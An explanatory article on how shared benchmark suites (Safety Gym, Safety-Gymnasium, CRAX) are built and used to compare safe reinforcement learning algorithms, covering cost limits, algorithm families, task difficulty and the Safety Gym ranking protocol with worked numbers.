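# Using shared benchmarks to judge progress in safe reinforcement learning

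## Safe reinforcement learning and the need for common tests

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that acts in some environment, learns a task by trial and error. Safe reinforcement learning tries to limit the harm an agent does, both while it learns and once it is in use. Researchers who propose a new safe reinforcement learning algorithm usually run it and several older ones on the same simulated tasks, then report how well each did the task and how often each did something unsafe.

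Since 2019, many of these comparisons have used a shared suite, a fixed set of environments that anyone can download. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) was an early standard suite. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt and extended it, and *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) moved similar tasks onto graphics processors, where training runs up to 200 times faster. Results on such suites are the main evidence on whether newer safe algorithms improve on older ones.

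### A robot among hazards

A small two-wheeled robot moves around a simulated arena. One circle on the floor marks its goal, and several others mark hazards, which have no physical barriers to keep the robot out. At each time step, the robot senses where the goal and hazards are and sends commands to its wheels. The rule that turns sensor readings into commands is called the policy, and it is usually a neural network with thousands of adjustable numbers. At each step, the robot earns a small reward for moving towards the goal, plus a bonus if it reaches it, after which a new goal appears elsewhere. An episode is one complete run, which lasts 1,000 steps in Safety Gym, and the return is the total reward the robot collects during it.

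Training begins with a policy that moves the robot more or less at random. The algorithm runs the policy for some episodes, estimates which actions led to more reward than usual, updates the network to make those actions more likely, and repeats. A typical run lasts ten million steps, or ten thousand episodes. Training on reward alone does not discourage the robot from crossing a hazard on the shortest route. Safe reinforcement learning therefore adds a second signal, the cost, which is typically 1 for every step the robot spends in a hazard and 0 otherwise.

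Safety can then mean that the finished policy incurs little cost, or that the robot incurs little cost during training. A training run full of collisions can still produce a careful policy. Those collisions are harmless in a simulator but may do damage on a physical machine. In *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) give the example of a robot whose exploratory actions irrevocably damage its hardware. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced Safety Gym, Ray, Achiam and Amodei expected that simulators would fall short for problems involving people or very complex systems, and that training would move into the real world. The importance of safety during training depends partly on whether they were right. As Tomilin and colleagues note, some developers now train in simulation at large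 scale and transfer the result to physical robots, and for them the finished policy matters most. Others alternate between simulation and physical robots. In the navigation work of *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019), partly trained policies ran on a real robot to collect more data.

### The constrained problem

The usual mathematical statement of the goal is a constrained Markov decision process, for which the standard reference is a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. Write R(π) for the expected return of a policy π, meaning its average over many episodes, and C(π) for its expected cost per episode. The problem is then to

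maximise R(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ d,

where d, the cost limit, is a number that the designer picks in advance. Ray and colleagues set d at 25, and the 2026 evaluation in CRAX keeps the same figure. With a cost of 1 per unsafe step and episodes of 1,000 steps, a policy counts as safe if it spends on average no more than 2.5% of its time in hazards. Below the limit, further caution earns nothing: a policy with a cost of 5 is no better under this definition than one with a cost of 20. Ray and colleagues defend that feature on the ground that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, past which a lower cost no longer makes a system usefully safer. Many papers also apply a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, which shrinks rewards and costs the further they lie in the future. Tomilin and colleagues define the problem with discounting and then report plain sums.

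Because the limit on expected total cost applies to an average, it permits bad episodes as long as good ones offset them. On a task in which a simulated car drives to a goal, *Saute RL* (2022) reports that one constrained algorithm had an average cost of 13.72 during training, but one episode in ten had a cost of 48 or more and one in a hundred had a cost of 83 or more. Some stricter formulations bound the probability of a high-cost episode, or the average cost over the worst fraction of episodes. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) requires every state the agent visits to be safe. The limit on expected total cost remains the most common choice.

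### Why a fixed penalty is hard to set

A simpler approach is to keep the ordinary algorithm and subtract a penalty from the reward whenever something unsafe happens. OpenAI illustrates the problem with this approach using a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is too small relative to the fare, the car earns more by driving recklessly. With a constraint, the designer instead sets an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

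Several experiments show that penalties for unsafe behaviour are hard to set well. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a wide circle while staying inside a narrower safe region. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot violated the safety limit heavily, and with a weight of 5 it never learned to collect any reward. In *OptLayer*, Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017) trained a two-jointed arm to reach a target without touching an obstacle. With a penalty of 20 points per collision, the arm never learned to avoid the obstacle, partly because a collision ended the episode and the next episode offered new chances of reward. At 1,000 points, the arm stayed near its starting pose and ignored its targets. Penalties of 100 and 200 produced similar rewards, but the larger one halved the number of collisions. Dalal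 and colleagues kept the size of the penalty fixed and varied how close to a boundary it began to apply. They tried six margins on four tasks and found that the best margin was different for each task, with no trend that would help predict it.

All three teams were promoting an alternative to the fixed penalty, and none of them tried closely spaced penalty weights. A weight between 1 and 5 might well have worked in the circle task, but finding it would have taken more full training runs, and each failed attempt on a real machine is unsafe. Ray and colleagues add that the right weight can't be calculated in advance from a desired level of safety, and that even a weight that is right for the final policy doesn't ensure safety during training.

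In constrained reinforcement learning, someone must still write the cost function, and critics have argued that the approach merely moves the problem of specifying good behaviour from one function to another. Ray and colleagues reply that separating costs from rewards is useful in itself, because a rule against striking people applies whatever the robot is building, while a reward for building one product is of little use for the next. They present this as a conjecture, which seems appropriate.

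### The main families of algorithm

Most of the algorithms below extend TRPO or PPO, two standard methods that do not account for cost. Both keep each update small, because a large change to a neural network policy can severely degrade its performance. TRPO explicitly limits how far the policy can move, and PPO clips the quantity it maximises.

Lagrangian methods adjust the penalty on cost automatically during training. They maximise R(π) − λ(C(π) − d), where d is the cost limit and the multiplier λ is the current penalty per unit of cost. After each policy update, they replace λ with max(0, λ + α(C(π) − d)) for some small step size α. If the limit is 25 and the policy's cost is 60, λ rises by 35α. Once the cost drops below 25, λ falls again. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian apply this to the two standard methods, PPO and TRPO. The multiplier rises only after the policy has exceeded the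 limit, so a safe policy can be expected only once training has converged. The starting value of λ also matters. When Achiam and colleagues started it at 1,000 on their simplest robot, the policy stayed within the limit but lost much of its return.

The delay also makes cost swing above and below the limit. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) treat these swings as a control engineering problem. The ordinary update adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control. Their version adds a term proportional to the present violation and another that responds to how fast the cost is changing, much as a good thermostat eases off before the room reaches its target temperature.

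CPO, the algorithm of Achiam and colleagues, applies the cost limit at every update. It approximates reward and cost as linear functions of the network's parameters near the current policy, then looks for the change that most improves reward while keeping predicted cost at or below d and the new policy close to the old. It computes the multiplier from scratch each time. If no nearby policy meets the limit, it takes a step aimed only at reducing cost. The accompanying theorem bounds how far one update can overshoot the limit, but the bound is loose in practice because it contains the factor γ/(1 − γ)², which equals 9,900 at the common setting γ = 0.99. The Lyapunov methods of Chow and colleagues also restrict each update. They start from a policy that already meets the limit and convert the limit on a whole episode into a separate condition at each state.

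Penalty methods return to a single objective, with a penalty that is zero when the policy is safe. The best-known is P3O, introduced by Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022) in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Its penalty is κ × max(0, predicted excess over the limit). According to *CSPO* (2026), the penalised problem has the same solutions as the constrained one provided κ is at least as large as the ideal Lagrange multiplier. Nobody knows that multiplier beforehand, so κ remains a hyperparameter that someone must choose before training. Tomilin and colleagues describe P3O as raising the coefficient while the policy violates the limit. They also test CRPO (2021), which has no multiplier and takes a reward-improving step when cost is within the limit and a cost-reducing step otherwise.

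First-order methods are designed to make much the same update as CPO with simpler calculations. CPO needs second-order information and must in effect invert a very large matrix to use it. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020), or FOCOPS, first finds the best policy that satisfies the constraints, regardless of whether the network can represent it. It then uses ordinary gradients to train the network to match that policy as closely as possible.

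Sauté, the method in *Saute RL*, gives the robot its remaining cost budget along with its sensor readings, so the same policy can take a short cut early in an episode and keep well clear of hazards once the budget is nearly gone. It aims to keep practically every episode within budget, which is stricter than keeping the average cost within budget.

A last family of methods learns a model of the world. An ordinary algorithm must keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them, whereas an agent that can predict an action's outcome may be able to rule the action out without trying it. *ActSafe* (2024) keeps a pessimistic set of policies that it can treat as safe, and explores with the one that leads to where its model is most uncertain. Dalal and colleagues learn a much smaller model, which predicts quantities such as distance to a wall one step ahead. Their "safety layer" uses these predictions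 to replace each proposed action with the nearest one predicted to be safe. Pham and colleagues make the same kind of correction using constraints on the robot's movement.

### How papers compared methods before Safety Gym

Until late 2019, each team largely built its own tests. Ray and colleagues sort the earlier work by how it measured safety during training. Some teams plotted expected cost as training progressed and preferred the method whose curve had fewer or smaller spikes above the limit. Others, including Saunders, Sastry and colleagues in *Trial without Error* (2017), counted unsafe events. In that paper, a person, and later a program imitating that person, blocked an agent's dangerous moves in Atari games.

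| Work | Tasks | Unsafe event | Measure of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achiam and colleagues | Simulated robots run in a circle or gather apples | Leaving the safe region; touching a bomb | Cost curve against a limit |
| Saunders and colleagues | Pong, Space Invaders, Road Runner | Outcomes the researchers stipulated, such as a paddle near the bottom of the screen | Running total of catastrophes |
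| Pham and colleagues | Robot arm reaches for targets | Collision | Running total of collisions |
| Dalal and colleagues | A ball or spaceship steers to a target | Crossing a boundary | Running total of episodes that end in a violation |
| Chow and colleagues | Agent crosses a 25 × 25 grid | Each step on an obstacle | Cost curve against limits of 1 and 5 |
| *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* | Running, circle and gathering tasks; robot navigation | Excess speed, leaving a region, touching bombs, energy of collisions | Cost curve against a limit, which was 100 for navigation |

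Judging curves by eye allowed generous readings. In the navigation task of the 2019 Lyapunov paper, every algorithm finished with its cost above the limit. The authors still ranked their own methods first, based on the share of trips in which the robot reached its goal before using up the collision allowance. That may be a sensible measure for a robot, but it doesn't show whether the average cost met the limit.

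Violation counts are hard to compare across papers because each paper counts differently. In the tests of Achiam and colleagues, a robot that spends 40 steps in an unsafe state incurs a cost of 40. In the tests of Dalal and colleagues, the same robot would record one violation, because the first violation ends the episode. Dalal and colleagues also counted violations in evaluation episodes interleaved with training, not in the training episodes themselves. The cost curves for CPO mostly show the raw cost plus a learned estimate of the chance of entering an unsafe state soon.

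The teams also defined success differently. CPO's developers counted it a success because it held expected cost close to the limit. Dalal and colleagues wanted no violations at all and reported none across ten random seeds on each of four tasks. By their standard CPO's result is a failure, and they called the method unsuitable for their purposes without running it. They compared their safety layer only with an ordinary algorithm, with and without a reward penalty. A reader therefore cannot infer that if A beat B in one paper and B beat C in another, A probably beats C.

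Even when papers used the same tasks, the baseline algorithms differed. The 2019 Lyapunov paper borrowed the circle and gathering tasks from Achiam and colleagues, but replaced the original CPO with a version based on PPO that omitted CPO's final check on each step. This version is the same as one of the paper's own algorithms. The authors chose it partly because it needed less computation and allowed a more even comparison with their other methods, but the results provide little evidence about CPO as published.

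Someone had to run both CPO and the safety layer on the same task, with the same cost function and limit, to find out which suited a given robot better. DeepMind had published a set of small grid worlds for AI safety in 2017, but designated only one for measuring progress on safe exploration.

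## How a shared safety environment is built

Safety Gym let researchers run methods such as CPO and the safety layer on identical tasks. It consists of a toolkit for building simulated environments and a suite of 27 ready-made ones. Both use the physics simulator MuJoCo to compute how bodies move and collide. Ray and colleagues built the suite by combining a small set of robots, tasks and unsafe elements.

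### The parts of Safety Gym

The suite has three robots. Point moves on a flat plane, with one control for turning and another for driving forwards or backwards. Car has two separately driven wheels, so the policy must coordinate both even to drive straight. Doggo walks on four legs with three controls each. Its designers wanted it to stay upright and travel a little under random commands, which are what an untrained policy produces.

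Each robot can attempt three tasks. In Goal, it drives to a series of target circles. In Button, several buttons stand around the arena, and the robot must press whichever one the environment highlights. In Push, it moves a box into a target circle. All three tasks reward progress and completion in much the same way.

The unsafe elements come in five kinds:

- Hazards are circles on the floor that the robot can drive through.
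- Vases are small, fragile blocks that move when the robot touches them.
- Pillars are rigid obstacles that stop the robot.
- Buttons become unsafe in the Button task, where pressing the wrong one incurs a cost.
- Gremlins are objects that move around quickly, so the robot has to keep out of their way.

Every combination of robot and task comes in three levels. The nine Level 0 environments have no unsafe elements and are used for debugging. If an algorithm can't drive Car to a goal in an empty arena, its failure among hazards is weak evidence of how it handles safety. The 18 environments in Levels 1 and 2 are meant for measuring progress.

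Level 2 is more crowded than level 1. According to the documentation for Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* tasks, which come from Safety Gym, level 1 has eight hazards in an area 3 units square. Level 2 has ten hazards and ten vases in an area 4 units square, so the hazards are more thinly spread and the extra danger comes from the vases. In Safety-Gymnasium's *Push* tasks, level 1 has two hazards and one pillar, and level 2 has four of each. Level 1 of *Goal* also has one vase that the robot may hit without penalty. This vase keeps the robot's sensor input the same size at both levels, so a policy trained on one can run unchanged on the other. Ray and colleagues suggest using such pairs of levels to study how well an agent adapts when safety requirements change.

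Safety Gym draws a new layout at the start of every episode. The code in *engine.py* places objects one at a time at random, rejects positions too close to other objects, and checks that the robot doesn't start in an unsafe state. Because the layout changes, a policy has to respond to what its sensors detect rather than memorise one safe route. However, Safety Gym doesn't reserve any layouts for testing, so a good score shows that a policy can handle new arrangements of familiar objects, but not more hazards or unfamiliar ones.

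Training on all 18 environments takes a lot of computation, so Ray and colleagues recommend a subset of six for teams with little computing power: PointGoal1, PointGoal2, PointButton1, PointPush1, CarGoal1 and DoggoGoal1. They trained Point and Car for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million. One run on each of the 18 environments therefore takes 720 million steps, 600 million of them for Doggo, while one run on each of the six takes 150 million. The subset includes every robot, task and level at least once, but four of its environments use Point, the easiest robot to control, and only one is at level 2.

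### One step of PointGoal1

PointGoal1 combines the Point robot, the Goal task and level 1. In the Safety-Gymnasium version, the policy receives 60 numbers at each step. Twelve come from motion sensors that measure quantities such as acceleration, velocity and rotation. The other 48 come from three simulated lidars, one each for the goal, the hazards and the vase. Each lidar divides the circle around the robot into 16 sectors and measures how close the nearest object of its type is in each sector.

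OmniSafe (2023), a code library for safe reinforcement learning, includes a version of this environment that shows how the readings work. An object at distance D gives a reading of

max(0, 3 − D) / 3,

which is 0 at 3 units or more and rises to 1 when the object overlaps the robot. The reading also spills into neighbouring sectors, so it changes smoothly as the robot turns. A real lidar measures the distance to whatever surface its laser hits. Here, each kind of object has its own sensor, so the policy never has to learn to recognise a hazard.

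Suppose the centre of the goal is 1.50 units away and the centre of a hazard directly on the route is 0.21 units away. The strongest goal reading is then 0.50 and the strongest hazard reading is 0.93. The policy converts its 60 inputs into two numbers between −1 and 1, one for driving and one for turning. The simulator applies these commands, and the robot moves 0.02 units straight ahead.

The reward is β × (previous distance to the goal − new distance), plus a bonus if the robot has arrived. The scale β and the bonus are both 1 by default in Safety Gym. The goal is now 1.48 units away, so the robot earns 0.02. The hazard has a radius of 0.2 in OmniSafe's version, and its centre is now 0.19 units away, so the step has a cost of 1. The cost would still be 1 if the robot were inside two hazards at once. Safety-Gymnasium returns the cost separately from the reward, along with the next observation,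 and the cycle repeats until the episode ends.

At this speed, driving across the middle of one hazard takes 20 steps and adds 20 to the episode's cost, so a limit of 25 allows about one such crossing per episode. Driving around the hazard doesn't directly reduce the reward for reaching that goal, because the distance rewards add up to the robot's starting distance minus its final distance, whatever route it takes. But the detour takes time, so the robot reaches fewer goals before the episode ends. This loss can be small. In an example episode from CRAX's level 1 Point Goal task, the PPO agent cut through hazards and reached 33 goals, while the CRPO agent steered around most of them and reached 31.

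### The tasks in Safety-Gymnasium and CRAX

In Safety-Gymnasium, Ji and colleagues kept Safety Gym's robots and tasks and added more. The new robots include a racing car and a four-legged Ant. In the new Velocity tasks, robots earn more reward by moving faster but incur a cost above a set speed. In Circle, the robot earns reward for following a circle that extends beyond the permitted region. Some environments split one robot's body between several agents, and others supply more realistic camera images. In another group of environments, one robotic hand throws a ball to another while a finger joint must stay within half its normal range.

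CRAX has eight tasks, some inherited from Safety-Gymnasium and some new. Tomilin and colleagues designed the lowest difficulty level so that most existing methods could learn something useful, and the highest to leave substantial room for improvement. The levels of each task differ mainly in one thing. The last column below gives the average cost incurred by PPO, an algorithm that ignores cost. The cost limit is 25.

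| Task | Objective | Source of cost | Levels 1, 2 and 3 | PPO's cost at each level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | Reach a series of goals | Hazards | 12, 16 and 20 hazards | 100; 97; 193 |
| Point Circle | Orbit at a set radius | Leaving the arena; hazards | Arena shrinks; 0, 1 and 2 hazards | 45; 99; 99 |
| Point Push | Push a block to a goal | Hazards | Goal speed of 0, 0.3 and 0.6 | 228; 368; 461 |
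| Reacher Reach | Reach a target with a two-jointed arm | Any part of the arm over a hazard | 4, 7 and 10 hazards | 85; 74; 106 |
| Humanoid Velocity | Move forward | Exceeding a speed limit | 1.41, 1.06 and 0.71 m/s | 1,153; 1,245; 607 |
| Humanoid Height | Move forward | Rising above a height limit | 1.30, 1.15 and 1.00 m | 20; 52; 54 |
| Spider Lift | Walk forward on six legs | Restricted feet touching the floor | 2, 3 and 4 restricted feet | 60; 59; 136 |
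| Walker Pathway | Walk along a path | Stepping in hazards; falling | Gaps between hazards of up to 6, 4 and 2 m | 15; 22; 37 |

Several of these costs vary with the severity of the violation instead of being either 0 or 1. In Humanoid Height, the cost grows as the robot rises further above the limit. In Walker Pathway, the cost is lower for grazing the edge of a hazard than for landing in the middle. So a cost of 25 doesn't always mean 25 unsafe steps here, although it does in Safety Gym.

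### Limits that do not bind

A task can test whether an algorithm stays within a cost limit only if pursuing reward alone would exceed that limit. Researchers check this by training an algorithm that ignores cost. Ray and colleagues did this with PPO and TRPO, and both algorithms earned high returns by acting unsafely. In a table of 26 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, Ji and colleagues report PPO costs from 1.3 to 38 times the limit.

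CRAX fails this check in three of its 24 combinations of task and level. PPO stays within the limit at level 1 of Humanoid Height and at levels 1 and 2 of Walker Pathway. Tomilin and colleagues acknowledge that the limit does not bind on the two level 1 tasks and that methods differ there only in reward. They still include all three combinations when counting how often each algorithm earned the highest return while staying safe. PPO gets one win at level 1 and one at level 2, even though it does not optimize for safety.

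When the cost limit doesn't bind, a Lagrangian method whose multiplier starts at zero should behave like the ordinary algorithm it is built on. On level 1 of Humanoid Height, however, PPO-Lagrangian's return was 2,793 and PPO's was 5,230, possibly because the CRAX version updates the multiplier using cost per step. Episodes that end early because the robot falls could exceed the per-step allowance even if their total cost stayed below 25. Chance may also have contributed. Either way, the gap is not evidence that PPO-Lagrangian is safer in any way the limit was meant to capture.

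The result of the check also depends on the algorithm. Tomilin and colleagues tried SAC, a standard algorithm that stores past experience and learns from it repeatedly. SAC exceeded the limit on level 1 of Humanoid Height, where PPO had not. An algorithm that finds different ways to earn reward may therefore exceed a limit that another stays within. One remedy is to check with several algorithms that ignore cost.

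Another remedy is to tighten the limit. PPO would exceed a limit of 10 on every task in the table. Tomilin and colleagues tried PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15, 25 and 35 and found that it adapted to each. Lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced its return much more than raising the limit to 35 increased it. Choosing a suitable limit for each task would also account for differences in episode length. CRAX episodes last 200 steps in Reach and 2,000 in Velocity. If each unsafe step counts as 1 toward the limit, a limit of 25 allows the robot to be unsafe for 12.5% of a Reach episode but only 1.25% of a Velocity episode.

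Even when PPO exceeds the limit, safety and reward don't necessarily conflict. On Safety-Gymnasium's PointPush1, PPO had a return of 0.82 and a cost of 58. RCPO, a Lagrangian method, was both safer and better at the task, with a return of 4.35 and a cost of 23. On level 2 of CRAX's Point Goal, FOCOPS scored 73 and stayed within the limit, while PPO scored 30 and exceeded it. Some hazards at that level are solid, so avoiding them may help the robot move around. In both cases, PPO had clearly not found the best policy available without a limit. To measure the conflict properly, researchers would need the best possible return with and without the limit, and nobody knows either figure for these tasks.

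### Room for improvement

A task also needs a large enough gap between poor and best possible results for algorithms to differ. Ji and colleagues found negligible differences in return on the Velocity tasks, but clear differences on navigation tasks, where layouts are more random. On the Ant version of Velocity, seven of the eight constrained algorithms earned returns between 3,071 and 3,297, and all eight stayed within the limit. This is partly because the robot earns reward for speed but may exceed the speed threshold on only 25 of its 1,000 steps. Once it moves just below the threshold almost all the time, it can earn little more reward.

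However, "negligible" is too strong for some of the Velocity tasks. On the swimming robot task, the algorithms that met the limit earned between 50% and 91% of PPO's return. Differences were larger on some navigation tasks. When the racing car drove to goals at level 1, the five algorithms that met the limit earned between 26% and 119% of PPO's return.

Many navigation tasks have the opposite problem of being too hard. On CarButton1, all eight constrained algorithms earned between −19% and 8% of PPO's return. On DoggoGoal2, PPO earned 42, while no constrained algorithm earned more than 0.28. Their costs were also close to zero, as they would be for a robot that barely moves. Such a result counts as safe but doesn't show which algorithm handles the trade-off best. Ray and colleagues had the same difficulty with Doggo in 2019. Averaged over Doggo's six constrained environments, PPO-Lagrangian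 earned 0% of PPO's return and TRPO-Lagrangian earned 5%.

Difficulty levels reduce the risk that a whole suite is too easy or too hard. PPO earned about the same return on CarGoal1 and CarGoal2, but its cost rose from 59 to 216, so the second level made safety harder without making the basic task much harder. Among algorithms that stayed within the cost limit, the highest return was 57% of PPO's on CarGoal1 and 10% on CarGoal2. A new algorithm therefore has far more room to improve on CarGoal2, though some of the gap may be unavoidable for any safe agent.

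Results on CRAX's hardest levels are similarly difficult to interpret. At level 3 of Spider Lift, the robot must walk with four of its six feet off the floor. All five methods that met the limit earned a return of 0.1 or less. This might mean that current algorithms are inadequate, or that the robot can't walk usefully under this restriction. A hand-designed gait that met the limit would settle the question, but Tomilin and colleagues don't report one.

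With camera images, most CRAX tasks are too hard to be useful for comparing safe algorithms. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO and three constrained methods on 64 × 64 colour images, taken either from the robot or from outside it. On five of the eight level 1 tasks, no method learned a meaningful policy. Since even PPO, which has no safety constraint, failed on those tasks, the main obstacle was learning from images rather than learning to be safe. On the three Point tasks, every method earned less reward from images than from the usual sensor readings, and the constrained methods met the safety limit less reliably. With the outside camera, no method learned to push the block. These three tasks could still measure progress in safe learning from images, but the other five can't until an unconstrained algorithm can learn them.

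### Other designs

Safety Gym, Safety-Gymnasium and CRAX all give the algorithm a cost signal when it does something unsafe. According to Ray and colleagues, the agent in DeepMind's AI Safety Gridworlds learns only from a visible reward, while a hidden performance function measures whether it has achieved the objective safely. This tests what happens when the designer's instructions leave something out. A constrained algorithm has no special advantage there unless it also receives a cost signal.

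Safe-control-gym, a suite that Yuan and colleagues published in 2022, tests whether a controller still works when conditions change. According to Ji and colleagues, it lets researchers disturb a robot's inputs and state, and alter properties such as its mass. Safety Gym varies the positions of objects but not each robot's body or controls, so a policy that performs well in its random layouts could still fail on a heavier robot.

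Offline benchmarks supply a fixed dataset of recorded behaviour, and the algorithm learns from it without acting in the environment. Every algorithm starts with the same data, and training causes no new unsafe events. These benchmarks test whether an algorithm can learn a safe policy from behaviour that may itself have been unsafe, but they can't measure how safely it explores.

### What fast simulation makes affordable

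Simulation speed limits how thoroughly researchers can compare algorithms. Safety-Gymnasium mostly simulates robots on ordinary processors, while CRAX runs thousands of copies of an environment at once on a graphics processor, where the learning also takes place. Tomilin and colleagues measured both on the same machine, using three tasks that exist in both suites. Safety-Gymnasium was faster with only a few copies, but it levelled off between 3,000 and 20,000 steps per second and ran out of memory beyond 256 copies. CRAX peaked at about 340,000 steps per second on Humanoid Velocity and about 1 million on the other two tasks. These peaks were 25 to 180 times higher than Safety-Gymnasium's.

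A run of 500 million steps takes about seven hours at 20,000 steps per second and just over eight minutes at 1 million steps per second. A full comparison requires many such runs. Eight algorithms, eight tasks, three levels and ten seeds come to 1,920 runs, or nearly a trillion steps. Tomilin and colleagues report that their full evaluation takes two weeks on one graphics processor and would take close to a year with Safety-Gymnasium. Researchers can use the time saved to run more seeds and search more widely for good hyperparameters, both of which affect how reliable a ranking is.

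Because CRAX is fast enough to train for far more steps, its designers made Point Goal and Point Push harder than the originals, with more crowded hazards of different shapes and sizes. The simulator doesn't yet support every type of collision in standard MuJoCo, which limits the situations CRAX can represent.

Fast simulation benefits some algorithms more than others. PPO collects a large batch of experience, learns from it and discards it, which suits a graphics processor. SAC stores its experience, which makes training less regular. On Reacher Reach, a full run took 13 minutes with PPO and 41 minutes with SAC. A researcher with a fixed amount of computing time can therefore run PPO about three times as often, even if the two perform equally well after the same number of steps.

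On a physical robot, training would be limited mainly by the time needed to carry out the steps. In CRAX, each step represents 0.008 seconds of movement for Point and 0.05 seconds for Spider, so a run of 500 million steps would take 46 days of continuous movement for Point and 289 days for Spider. A ranking based on such long runs is relevant to developers who train in simulation, but it is a poor guide to which algorithm would learn best on a physical robot.

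## How return and cost become a ranking

A comparison gives each algorithm several numbers for each task, and usually no algorithm is best on all of them. Ranking the algorithms therefore requires a rule that turns return and cost into an order. Safety Gym came with such a rule, and later suites kept its central idea that a policy must first meet the cost limit.

### The Safety Gym protocol

Ray and colleagues take three measurements from each training run. The final return R and the final cost C are averages per episode at the end of training. The cost rate ρ covers the whole run:

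ρ = (sum of all costs during training) / (number of training steps).

Safety Gym records a separate cost for each kind of unsafe element, but the protocol uses only the combined cost, so hitting a vase counts the same as hitting a gremlin.

Episodes last 1,000 steps and the cost limit is 25, so the average training episode meets the limit if ρ is at most 25/1,000, or 0.025. Even at that rate, a run of 10 million steps contains 250,000 unsafe steps.

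Ray and colleagues call the choice of cost rate "potentially controversial" and give several reasons for it. A lower rate means that fewer unsafe things happened. Unlike total cost, it allows a rough comparison between runs of different lengths. They also prefer that it counts all cost, not just cost above the limit, because equal sums of cost typically carry equal risk.

They concede that the cost rate misses instability. Suppose one run has a cost of 25 in every episode, and another alternates between equally long stretches at 0 and 50. Both have a cost rate of 0.025, although the second is clearly less desirable. They also note that a much longer run can average away bad behaviour early on. If a robot has a cost rate of 0.1 for its first million steps and 0.01 afterwards, its overall rate is 0.055 after 2 million steps and 0.019 after 10 million. The longer run falls below 0.025 even though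 it includes the same early accidents.

To compare two trained agents, Ray and colleagues apply two rules:

1. Any agent that exceeds the cost limit at the end of training ranks below every agent that meets it.
2. Among agents that meet the limit and trained for equally many steps, one dominates another if it is better on final return or cost rate and at least as good on the other.

The second rule often leaves two agents unranked, because one has the higher return and the other the lower cost rate. It is also hard to reconcile with the argument that safety has a saturation point. If two agents have equal returns and both stay under the limit throughout training, the one with the lower cost rate still dominates. Counting that difference makes sense if each unsafe step in training does real damage, but then it is odd to ignore the same difference in the finished policy.

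Comparing algorithms across a suite requires one more step, because a return of 20 may be excellent on one task and poor on another. Ray and colleagues divide each measurement by the corresponding result for PPO:

- normalised return = R / R_PPO
- normalised violation = max(0, C − d) / max(10⁻⁶, C_PPO − d)
- normalised cost rate = ρ / ρ_PPO

They then average each quantity over environments and seeds. PPO scores 1 on all three. A normalised violation of 0.5 means an algorithm exceeded the limit by half as much as PPO did.

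Dividing by PPO's results gives a lot of weight to tasks where PPO does badly. On Safety-Gymnasium's PointPush1, where PPO did far worse than RCPO, RCPO's normalised return is 5.3. In an average over 18 environments, that one task would add 0.29 to RCPO's score. The violation formula has a similar weakness when PPO stays within the limit. The denominator is then one millionth, so an algorithm that exceeds the limit by 1 gets a normalised violation of one million. The violation formula is therefore usable only in a suite where PPO clearly breaks the limit on every task.

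### Ranking five algorithms

These are the averages that Ray and colleagues report for Safety Gym's 18 constrained environments, with three seeds per environment:

| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.240 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

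The first step is to separate algorithms that meet the limit from those that don't. All five would fail under a literal reading of the rule, since every violation is above zero, but Ray and colleagues accept an average violation "within noise of zero". Some tolerance is necessary because the formula counts overshoots and ignores undershoots. If an algorithm finishes half its runs at a cost of 20 and half at 30, its average cost is exactly 25, but its average violation is still positive. The protocol doesn't specify a threshold for acceptable noise. This hardly matters here, because the two Lagrangian methods have violations close to zero and CPO has 59% of PPO's excess cost.

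CPO therefore ranks below both Lagrangian methods, even though it earned more than twice the return of either. The protocol doesn't rank CPO, PPO and TRPO against each other.

Of the two Lagrangian methods, TRPO-Lagrangian has the higher return and PPO-Lagrangian has the lower cost rate. Neither is better on both measures, so the protocol does not rank one above the other.

The result changes on Safety Gym's recommended subset of six environments, where TRPO-Lagrangian has a return of 0.565 and a cost rate of 0.322, and PPO-Lagrangian has a return of 0.380 and a cost rate of 0.323. TRPO-Lagrangian dominates here, though its cost rate is lower by only 0.001. It also dominates on the six Point environments, but not on the six Car or six Doggo environments. Its lead in return over the full suite comes mostly from Point, where its return is 0.565 and PPO-Lagrangian's is 0.348. On Car, the two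 returns are nearly equal, at 0.374 and 0.373.

An alternative is to let return compensate for unsafe behaviour. Give each algorithm the score

return − w × violation,

where the weight w expresses how much the reader cares about exceeding the limit. At w = 1, eliminating all of PPO's excess cost is worth as much as all of PPO's return. CPO scores 0.784 − 0.593w and TRPO-Lagrangian scores 0.331 − 0.018w. CPO is ahead when

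0.784 − 0.593w > 0.331 − 0.018w,

which means 0.453 > 0.575w, or w below about 0.79.

CPO ranks first only when w is between about 0.58 and 0.79. TRPO, which does not account for safety, ranks first below that range, and TRPO-Lagrangian ranks first above it. PPO-Lagrangian does not rank first at any weight, because it has a lower return and a higher violation than TRPO-Lagrangian, and this score leaves out the cost rate, which is PPO-Lagrangian's one advantage.

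The break-even weight also depends on the choice of robots. On the Doggo environments, CPO earned 55% of PPO's return and exceeded the limit by slightly more than PPO did. Without Doggo, CPO's average return rises to 0.90 and its violation falls to 0.36. It then ranks above TRPO-Lagrangian at any weight below about 1.27. A reader who uses a weight of 1 would prefer TRPO-Lagrangian on the full suite but CPO on the Point and Car environments alone.

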